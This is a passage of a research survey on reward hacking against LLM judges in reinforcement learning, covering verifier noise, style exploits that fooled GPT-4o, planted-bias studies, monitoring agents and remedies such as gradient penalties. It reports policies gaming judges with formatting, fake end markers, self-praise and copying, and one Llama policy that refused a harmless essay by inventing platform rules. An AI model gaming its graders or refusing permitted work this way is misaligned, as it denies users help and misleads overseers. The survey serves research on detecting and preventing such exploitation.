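As Gupta and Joshi found, training can succeed despite many errors if the policy can't learn to cause them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a policy to write code, scored it with unit tests, and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of outputs. With a 20% chance of reversal, the final score was within about one percentage point of the score without reversals, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three. Reversal flips the sign of every advantage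 in the group, so on average the policy receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the original signal, in the same direction.

The researchers drew these errors at random each time, so no feature of the code could cause them. They then replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what kind of errors they made.

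Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a program that checked decimal addition and subtraction. A policy could learn to cause or avoid these errors. When the program rejected every answer in English, even the correct ones, a Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Wrong rejections mostly delayed learning, which supports using strict matching programs.

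Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage, and the amount depended on what the policy had to write to be accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy reached a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the checker also accepted any output containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it accepted any output containing "python". A model can write "Certainly" and then solve the problem properly, but to include "python", the policy began writing code and making up the result instead of calculating. Accepting an answer such as "{" is at least as harmful, because the answer contains no solution.

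### A style that GPT-4o marked as correct

Some exploits are harder to recognise than a lone bracket. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found one by accident while comparing four mixtures of rewards on four models. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. Su also tracked performance on SimpleQA, a factual test not used in training, again with GPT-4o as the judge. Near step 400, the share of SimpleQA answers judged correct began to climb from about 5% to about 95%.

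The model had not learned the answers. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% correct, but only 6.7% of all the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. Of the responses judged correct, 85% did not contain it. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as a share of the "correct" responses, but its table shows a share of all responses.) Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% in the training chart. The judge was consistent when it graded the same responses five times, with scores between 32% and 34%.

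The responses had changed in style, becoming longer and gaining headings, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

To test whether style alone raised scores, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' responses without changing the answers. The untrained Qwen3-4B's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When GPT-4o reformatted the exploiting model's HotpotQA responses, their score fell from 50.7% to 46.7%, which is consistent with the model having already found a style the judge favoured. The test isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o might have added facts while reformatting, and Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten responses contained the reference answer.

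SimpleQA's questions were new to the model, but the same judge graded its answers, so the test repeated the judge's error. A list of worthless strings like the one Lyu and colleagues used would probably have missed this flaw too, because the responses looked like real attempts. Su noticed the flaw because the jump was implausibly large, and confirmed it with a simple search for the reference answer.

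Su then replaced the judge's long instructions, which were full of examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. None of the many later runs showed the behaviour. This suggests the shorter prompt helped but doesn't prove it, because only one of the original 16 runs had shown the behaviour.

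## Meta's 2026 experiment: judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before it scores can still be fooled. In mathematics, Huang and colleagues' policy fooled a reasoning judge with a lone bracket, though that judge was small and its task was to match answers. For open-ended requests, which have no reference answer, reasoning judges had done better than other judges on fixed tests. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University tested whether this advantage lasts when a policy trains against the judge. It seemed to last, but their best policy's responses cast doubt on that result.

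### Training the judges and the policies

The experiment used OpenAI's gold-score method from 2022. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with downloadable weights, running at its highest reasoning effort. The judge scored responses to general requests from 0 to 9. These responses came from Tulu 3, a public dataset of requests answered by many models. Liu and colleagues used the scores to create about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges.

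These smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of their cost, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a step called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning themselves, with the reward

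reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² ÷ 81

The largest possible error is 9 points, so a valid score receives a reward between 0 and 1. A judge that misses by 2 points receives 1 − 4/81, or 0.95, and one that gives no valid score receives −1. Reinforcement learning, the second step, mainly taught the judges to finish their replies properly. It reduced the share of malformed outputs from 5% to 10% after distillation alone to less than 1%.

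The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all of which already followed instructions and answered without a reasoning trace. GRPO trained them for up to 1,200 steps on requests that the judges had not seen, with eight answers per request. The reward for an answer was an average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability p that the judge gave to each:

reward = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

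A judge that assigns a 70% probability to 8 and 30% to 9 therefore returns 8.3. Whole-number scores would often tie, and under GRPO tied scores give the policy no training signal. With the averaged score, the policy can keep changing even when every answer scores close to 9.

In early trials, policies produced answers written to manipulate the judge. To give the main experiment some protection against this, Liu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions to mark where each answer began and ended, and added a rule that any answer crafted to win a high score counts as very poor.

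### Scores from non-reasoning judges

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the full 9 points from their training judge, while the gold judge's scores for the same answers fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores generally peaked higher and fell later, much as they had with larger reward models in 2022, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

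Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with that largest judge. First, they trained the Llama policy with KL penalties of four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, but the policy hacked the reward at every strength. Then they had the gold judge write a rubric for each request, and gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge during its training and when it scored the policies. The rubrics made the judge agree with the gold judge more often, but the policies still hacked the reward.

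### A gold score that kept rising

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies again nearly reached the maximum training score. This time the gold score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who saw only these two curves would have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem and that longer training helps.

The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did not produce this pattern. Policies trained with it reached a higher peak gold score and hacked less severely than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but their gold scores still declined.

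### What the top-scoring policy wrote

Liu and colleagues then read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a harmless 350-word essay on personal habits, it refused, claiming that a platform policy prohibited writing text. It then added a line that made the answer look finished and a comment praising the refusal as correct. After that, it made up rules that banned the request and repeated at length that the user had broken them. The researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

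The gold judge gave the refusal to write the essay 9 out of 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented rules as real, concluded that refusing was right and noted that the answer contained nothing adversarial. Whether a refusal deserves a high score depends on which rules apply, and the judge's only source for these rules was the answer it was grading.

Better instructions did not help the gold judge detect the trick. Liu and colleagues changed the format, wording and structure of its prompt, described the trick in it, and put rules against the trick in the system message, which gpt-oss-120b has been trained to prioritize over other text. Counting refusals would have exposed the policy at once, but a developer would have to suspect refusals before thinking to count them.

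Gao and colleagues had expected that a capable policy might suddenly discover a flaw, and that its gold score would then drop. Here the gold score rose steeply instead, because the gold judge had the same flaw as the training judge. This late rise resembles the jump in *When the Judge Gets Played*, where GPT-4o graded both the training answers and the test. A limit like DeepSeek's 400 steps for R1's reward models would have ended Liu and colleagues' runs during the slow phase, although steps in such different set-ups aren't really comparable.

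### The same tricks on a public benchmark

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of one of the tests DeepSeek used for R1, has GPT-4.1 choose the better of two answers, one from the model being tested and one from a fixed baseline model. The judge in the experiment scored one answer at a time. The test's requests also differ from those in the experiment. The figures below are style-adjusted win rates.

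| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, 4B reasoning judge that scores single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The policy that had learned to refuse scored 89.6 on creative writing, which matched DeepSeek-R1 within the margin of error. Nemotron, a model from the same Llama 3.1 family with almost nine times as many parameters, scored 36.4.

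The other Llama policy in the table learned from a judge that compared pairs of answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. This policy did answer the request, but then restated it with extra demands, such as particular headings and a particular last word, and supplied another answer that met them. It also inserted false signs that the text had ended and repeated that its answer was correct. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake the extra demands for the user's own, so it marked down the baseline's answer for ignoring them.

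For the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 must still write its own answer before it judges, a safeguard like the one that worked in Zhou's experiment. But it has both competing answers from the start. In the judgment Liu and colleagues published, its "own" answer reproduced the policy's program in the format the policy had invented.

The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard as the Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. They inspected 100 answers, all from the Llama policy, so it is less clear how the Qwen policies earned their high gold scores.

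### Which reasoning judges kept the gold score high

To find out what made the difference, Liu and colleagues varied how the judges learned to reason. One set of reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning alone, without distillation. Another set learned from shorter reasoning that gpt-oss-120b generated at its low and medium effort settings.

They also measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 responses set aside from the Tulu 3 data. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the judges' disagreement with what chance would produce:

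alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Disagreement here is the squared difference between two scores, so one large error counts for more than several small ones. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell |
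| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Fell |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | Most severe hacking of the three effort levels |

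Without distillation, reasoning judges led to the same kind of hacking as non-reasoning judges. An ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning model that had not been trained as a judge produced only small gains in the gold score.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that it can be critical to teach a judge how to reach its verdicts, not only which verdicts to reach. But their own inspection suggests another explanation. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b can probably be fooled by the same tricks. A trick that works on the distilled judge is then likely to work on the gold judge too, which raises the policy's gold score. A trick that works on a less similar judge is more likely to fail on the gold judge, which lowers the score. If this explanation is right, policies exploited both kinds of judge, but only some of the exploits lowered the gold score.

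Both explanations can be partly right. The published example of a refusal comes from step 1,100, and the slow rise before step 700 may include real improvement.

### Why agreement on a fixed test did not predict training

The 4-billion-parameter distilled judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge without distillation had almost identical agreement scores, 85.94 and 85.99, but the gold scores of the policies trained with them moved in opposite directions. A developer choosing a judge by agreement would have picked the one with rubrics, which scored highest, and the policy trained with that judge also ended up hacking it.

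Part of the reason is that the 738 responses came from ordinary models that mostly attempted what the user asked. If none of the responses cited a made-up policy to justify a refusal, a judge's tendency to overrate such responses could not affect its agreement score. Tests that miss a judge's tendency to overrate empty answers do so for the same reason.

An average also hides which errors a judge makes. Raychev and colleagues, who trained policies to write stories through a form of DPO, show this with a short calculation. Let Δ measure how far training has raised the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model. The loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the judge picks the better response and −log σ(−βΔ) if it picks the worse one. Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method holds the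 policy to the reference model. Subtracting the gradients of the two losses gives

gradient with the wrong verdict − gradient with the right verdict = β × gradient of Δ

The gradient of Δ varies between pairs of responses. It is small when two stories are nearly the same, so a wrong verdict does little harm, but a wrong verdict can move the policy a long way when the stories differ in a habit the policy can easily repeat. Two judges that make the same number of errors can therefore train very different policies. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results but did not measure the effect.

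Meta's researchers saw a judge become worse for training policies as it became more accurate. They saved a reasoning judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of story pairs and the version from step 300 on 82.3%, but the policy trained with the step 250 version got the higher gold score.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that accuracy can also mislead because it doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. If one reward model scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.49, and a second scores them 1 and 0, both rank the answers correctly, but the policy learns more slowly from the first. This probably explains little of the Meta result. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which removes most of the difference between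 two such models, and Liu and colleagues' policies easily raised their training scores.

### An opposite ranking from Raychev and colleagues

The closest thing to a replication is Raychev and colleagues' study, in which verdict-only judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges did. This is fairly consistent with Liu and colleagues' results, despite the apparent contradiction, because Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues' judges also failed when trained that way. Raychev and colleagues could not distill their gold judge's reasoning because it gave only verdicts. When they instead distilled the reasoning of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, the resulting judge agreed with the gold judge on only 64.7% of pairs, compared with 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

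In both studies, the policies with the highest gold scores tended to be those trained with judges that worked like the gold judge. With gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, these judges had copied its long reasoning, while in Raychev and colleagues' study they gave a verdict straight away. Raychev and colleagues suggest that preferences shared between similar judges may account for part of their result, but they have not tested this. High gold scores did not guarantee good writing in their study either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge opened with the same line when the policy's gold score peaked.

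### When the gold score comes from a model

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth. Liu and colleagues' refusing policy would have appeared to do almost no hacking by this measure, because both judges gave it high scores.

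Adding more judges offers limited protection. Zhou's policy, trained against a Qwen judge, learned to write wrong answers that also fooled judges from the Llama and Gemma families, and a strict panel of all three still accepted 55% of them. Training directly against such a panel did not solve the problem.

Changing the gold judge's instructions may reveal more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared a model before and after training on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the training rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Either result alone would have made the comparison look simpler than it was. Liu and colleagues' gold judge used essentially the same instructions as the judges it was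 meant to check, and the refusing policy persisted despite their attempts to rewrite those instructions.

A gold score from a program is more secure, but it is possible only for tasks with known answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with up to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The judges saw no reference answers and replied yes or no without reasoning. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91% while its true accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones from the same family, but size did not predict this well across families. Late in training, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted between 47% and 89% of the same policy's wrong answers.

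Many of these answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum. They could pass a judge without misrepresenting its instructions. A second judge with the training judge's weakness at arithmetic would have given steadily rising scores, but comparing the answers with known ones made the failure obvious.

### Small policies and one gold judge

Liu and colleagues' policies had at most 8 billion parameters and wrote short answers without reasoning, so they differed greatly from the models leading developers train. Larger policies might behave better because they start with more ways to earn a high score without exploiting the judge, or worse because they find the judge's flaws sooner. Raychev and colleagues' results point towards the second possibility. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, their two smallest policies reached their highest gold scores near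 the end of a run of about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130.

A Google DeepMind experiment shows that judge hacking also happens with larger policies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge and known answers as a hidden check on accuracy. The reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked at 72.6% and begun to fall. When the policy also learned to write critiques of its own solutions for the judge to read, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. The critiques needed a word limit because, without one, the policy learned to win almost every time with long critiques that swayed the judge.

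The Meta experiment also relied on a single gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. This model may be unusually prone to accepting an invented policy, and a different gold judge might have exposed the refusals early. GPT-4.1's verdicts on Arena-Hard suggest that gpt-oss-120b is not the only model with this weakness, though both models come from OpenAI.

No human rated the answers at any stage, and the judges learned to match gpt-oss-120b's preferences instead of people's. This hardly matters for the refused essay, since any reader can see that the user got nothing. It matters more for the policies whose answers Liu and colleagues did not describe. Those policies' gold scores could reflect better answers, subtler tricks or both, and only a reader or a judge with different weaknesses could tell which.

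## Planted biases and hidden checks: measuring and slowing the exploitation of a judge

Meta's researchers discovered their policy's invented rules only by reading its answers. Reading takes time, and someone has to decide when to do it. Developers would rather know throughout a run how much of a rising score comes from better responses, but the score alone can't show this because it combines response quality and the judge's biases in a single number.

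### A judge with a known flaw

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by planting a bias of their own. They treat a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise is random, while the bias depends on features of the response that the judge happens to favour. In these terms, a policy is hacking the reward when the average bias rises and the average true quality does not. With an ordinary judge, nobody can observe either term. Wang and colleagues therefore had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model score every response twice. Once it graded the response against a rubric, which gave a "clean" reward. The other time it only looked for one planted feature. The policy received

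training score = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

For example, a response with a clean reward of 0.6 scores 1.1 if it has the planted feature, which beats a better response that scores 0.9 without it.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO either to follow detailed instructions or to answer medical questions. Each run had one planted feature, which was either particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed three-part layout. The researchers counted hacking as starting at the first step where the training score had diverged from the clean reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. Since any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

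| Planted feature | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | Medical questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy never exploited the bias in two further runs, one that rewarded warm closings in the instruction task and one that rewarded the three-part layout in medical answers.

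The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good responses and in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Suppose 20% of good responses and a third of poor ones contained self-praise. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 for the good responses and 0.5 for the poor ones, so the ratio is 0.5. Features with a low ratio mostly took longer to become common. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training reinforcing whatever accompanies good work, so a phrase that often appears in good responses becomes more common before the policy has begun to exploit it. Self-praise appeared more often in poor responses, so training the policy to do the task well initially discouraged it. This pattern is plausible but not established, because there were only six runs.

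Once hacking had begun, most of the features spread quickly, gaining at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference. The layout was also harder to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

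A bias that takes a long time to appear can still do the most damage. On HealthBench, a medical test, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It ended at 36.1 when self-praise was rewarded, 43.2 when warm closings were rewarded, and 44.4 when particular words were rewarded. A short trial run would not have revealed the self-praise bias. Testing with another LLM judge might not have revealed the damage either. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias.

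Planting a bias requires a second model call for each response, but no human labels or answer key. The clean reward still comes from an LLM judge with its own biases, so it is a reference point rather than ground truth. The method also measures only flaws that a developer has thought of. It is mainly useful for testing detection methods and remedies in runs where the developer knows what went wrong and when.

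### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

Wang and colleagues used their six hacked runs to test such an alarm, a language-model agent that could browse a training log, count phrases and run its own calculations. The log contained the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the clean rewards or any hint about the planted feature. The agent had to work out what had changed and identify the step at which hacking began.

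With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, the agent was off by 4 to 16 steps in five of the six runs. In the sixth, which used the three-part layout, it was 82 steps late, but hacking developed so gradually that its answer still fell within the range given by the different thresholds. The agent's errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs, compared with 198 to 420 for general-purpose coding agents.

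A simpler monitor read three responses, including their reasoning traces, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It flagged none of the three medical runs, even when it was also given the scores. This monitor judged each step separately, and a medical answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more questions looks normal on its own. The ending is suspicious only because it was rare early in training and widespread later. The successful agent compared early responses with late ones, identified a feature that had spread, and searched the steps in between for the point where it suddenly became more common.

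The agent's explanations were less reliable than its dates. For one of the self-praise runs, a version of the agent built on a different model gave a date that was off by only one step, but it wrongly attributed the exploitation to a formatting template. Fixing the template would have left the real flaw in place.

These results probably overstate the agent's ability somewhat. It read the logs of finished runs, in which the late responses made the hacking obvious, whereas during training it would have to detect the first signs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a policy that had simply improved. The agent's advantage is that it needs only the logs a developer already has.

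### A program that checks the judge

When a program can check the task, a developer can directly measure the gap between the judge's verdicts and the program's. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for computer-use agents, which are models that look at screenshots and operate software by clicking and typing. The policies trained on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark in the Chrome browser, the presentation software Impress and the operating system itself. An LLM judge supplied the reward, while OSWorld's program inspected the state of the computer after each attempt without affecting training.

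Let J be the share of attempts that the judge passes and G the share that the program passes. The measure is how much more J rises than G:

unconfirmed rise = (J at end − J at start) − (G at end − G at start)

Using changes instead of final values removes any leniency the judge showed from the start, before the policy could have learned to exploit it. The table gives results for the Qwen3-VL-8B policy over 75 training steps, in percentage points and averaged over the three kinds of task. The last column is the success rate on tasks not used in training, as measured by the program.

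| Source of the reward | Rise in J | Rise in G | Unconfirmed rise | J − G, start to end | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's program | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 to 12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 to 17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 to −13.9 | 25.6% |

With CUAJudge, the program confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent progress. CUAJudge views many screenshots at once, and another experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests why that is risky. As they added more screenshots from the same attempt, always including the decisive one, the share of the judge's acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. SeekJudge instead turns each attempt into a written timeline and then examines single screenshots to answer specific questions.

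OS-Themis is not necessarily the best judge to train against, even though it has the smallest unconfirmed rise. It is strict and passed far fewer attempts than the program did throughout training. Its pass rate barely rose, so the unconfirmed part of the rise had to be small. That part was 37% of the total rise for OS-Themis, compared with 31% for SeekJudge. On new tasks, the policy trained with OS-Themis did hardly better than the one trained with CUAJudge.

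Strictness can also hide exploitation, because wrong rejections offset wrong acceptances in the measure. Suppose at the start, the program passes 40 of 100 attempts and a strict judge passes 25 of those 40. By the end, the program passes 45 and the judge passes 33, but 10 of the 33 are failures that the policy has learned to disguise. The judge's total has risen by 8 and the program's by 5, so the unconfirmed rise is only 3 points despite 10 new false acceptances. A developer with both sets of verdicts can avoid this problem by counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

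The program also makes mistakes. In a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, Wan and colleagues found 71 on which the program disagreed with a judge based on OpenAI's Codex. A person who didn't know which verdict was the judge's agreed with the judge on 48 of them. So some of SeekJudge's unconfirmed rise may reflect real successes that the program missed. The same can't be assumed for CUAJudge's 25 points, because the 71 cases involved a different judge, and no policy had been trained on that judge's verdicts.

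SeekJudge rates each attempt on several scales, and a small statistical model combines the ratings into a reward. For the main runs, Wan and colleagues fitted this model to about 1,000 attempts labelled by OSWorld's program, which may have kept the judge's verdicts closer to the program's. As a check, they also trained a policy using a version fitted without those attempts. That policy succeeded on 36.5% of new Impress tasks, compared with 38.8% for the policy trained with the usual version and 30.4% for one trained on the program's own verdicts.

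Across two policies and three kinds of task, training with SeekJudge gave a success rate on new tasks 3.3 points higher (standard error 1.15) than training with the native program. Wan and colleagues believe SeekJudge is the first judge to match or beat the native program in such a comparison. The result is good evidence for model-based rewards, but 75 steps is a short run, and some of the policies that fooled judges in mathematics took several hundred steps to do so.

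A hidden program is useful mainly when a developer has programs for some tasks and wants to train on others as well. The check can be as simple as searching for the reference answer, as in *When the Judge Gets Played*. But a small gap on tasks with a program doesn't guarantee a small gap on tasks without one, where the policy may find different flaws in the judge.

### Penalising steep gains in reward

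Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to steer the policy away from a judge's errors without knowing what they are. They argue that an exploit is often a sharp peak in the reward. For example, a wrong answer with oddly arranged brackets may score highly, while the same answer with slightly different brackets scores poorly. True quality should change more gradually between similar answers. If so, a steep rise in reward is more likely to come from an error.

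The gradient measures how fast the average reward changes as training adjusts each of the policy's weights. Gradient regularisation subtracts a penalty for its size:

objective = average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, sharp or flat, but training never sits exactly there. If the reward falls by c × w² ÷ 2 when a single weight is a distance w from the top, the gradient has length c × w. At a distance of 0.1, a sharp peak with c = 100 has a squared gradient of 100, while a flat one with c = 1 has a squared gradient of 0.01. The penalty therefore steers training away from the sharp peak even if it is somewhat higher.

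To apply the penalty, the algorithm has to estimate how the gradient changes as the weights change. It calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction, calculates the gradient again and compares the two. Both calculations use the same outputs, so the policy doesn't have to generate new ones. In one set of experiments, this procedure lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

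For the main test with an LLM judge, the researchers trained small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while the smaller policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training with rewards from this judge or from a program.

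| Penalty | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing, though it had not prevented hacking in Meta's experiment. With the program, it lowered the smaller policy's score by about eight points, presumably because it also limited useful changes. The gradient penalty did better in all four columns. It made a poor judge usable, but both policies still ended well below what they achieved with a program and no penalty. The larger policy's figures come from single runs, and the smaller one's are averages of three.

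While training R1, DeepSeek replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy every few hundred steps. Ackermann and colleagues also offer a new explanation for this practice. In their summarisation experiments, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model, and no weaker KL penalty matched this. They found that the gradient shrank late in each interval, after the reward had levelled off, and that the reward model then judged the policy's outputs more accurately. Resets therefore seem to lead the policy to flatter peaks indirectly if the intervals are long enough, though it is unknown whether R1's were.

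The method fails if the judge is wrong over a broad region instead of at a sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could then cause reward hacking, and that a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They didn't encounter such a case, but a judge that rewards headings and a confident tone could be one. It would reward them in thousands of different wordings, and small changes to the text wouldn't lower the score much. The invented rules in Meta's experiment may have been similar, since the policy could phrase them in many ways. The method is best suited to exploits like brackets and stray tags.

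Training with the gradient penalty requires no gold score or list of known flaws. But a developer needs a trusted measure to choose γ, because a setting that permits more hacking could get a higher score from the judge.

### Fixes that make things worse

Penalising an exploit can backfire. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Judges for this task often have no reference answer and reward faithfulness, meaning that the documents support the answer. A policy can score well by copying the documents word for word.

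Nagori used simple word-overlap formulas instead of an LLM judge during training, so the results concern the criteria more than any particular judge. The experiment compared two fixes, a capped format penalty and cleaning, separately and together in six matched sets of runs. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone. One possible reason is that copied passages are usually well formed, so copying is an easy way to avoid a format penalty.

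Copying did real harm when it replaced the answer. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, policies from the original training set-up stated the correct answer themselves 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the untrained model. When a policy stated its answer before copying, the response still contained the answer, and the copied text was mostly clutter. A faithfulness judge would have rated the copied text highly in both cases.

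The evaluation tool also failed to score 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. The average over the remaining answers is therefore a poor measure of such a policy, and a developer should track how many outputs go unscored.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports similar problems with direct remedies. A penalty on copying made the model decline most questions. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. The paper's own method gives credit for sentences the model writes itself. Two LLM judges preferred the answers from this method to those from the other trained policies, but rated them only about as good as the untrained model's.

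A strict check can work well if it tests something the task requires. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), agents had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents, and an LLM judge graded the text against a rubric. Some agents wrote plain text into a file with a Word extension and still earned partial credit. The fix was a program that gave zero reward for a missing or invalid file, whatever the rubric score. The training reward kept rising steadily with this check but collapsed after step 40 without it.

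Setting the reward to zero when an output fails a check is safer than subtracting a penalty, because the policy can't make up for the failure by scoring higher elsewhere. If the judge gives an invalid file with excellent text 0.9, a deduction of 0.2 still leaves it ahead of a valid file that earns 0.6. The check works only if a program can recognise the fault, and it doesn't stop a policy from filling a valid file with text that the judge overrates.

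### Repairing the judge during the run

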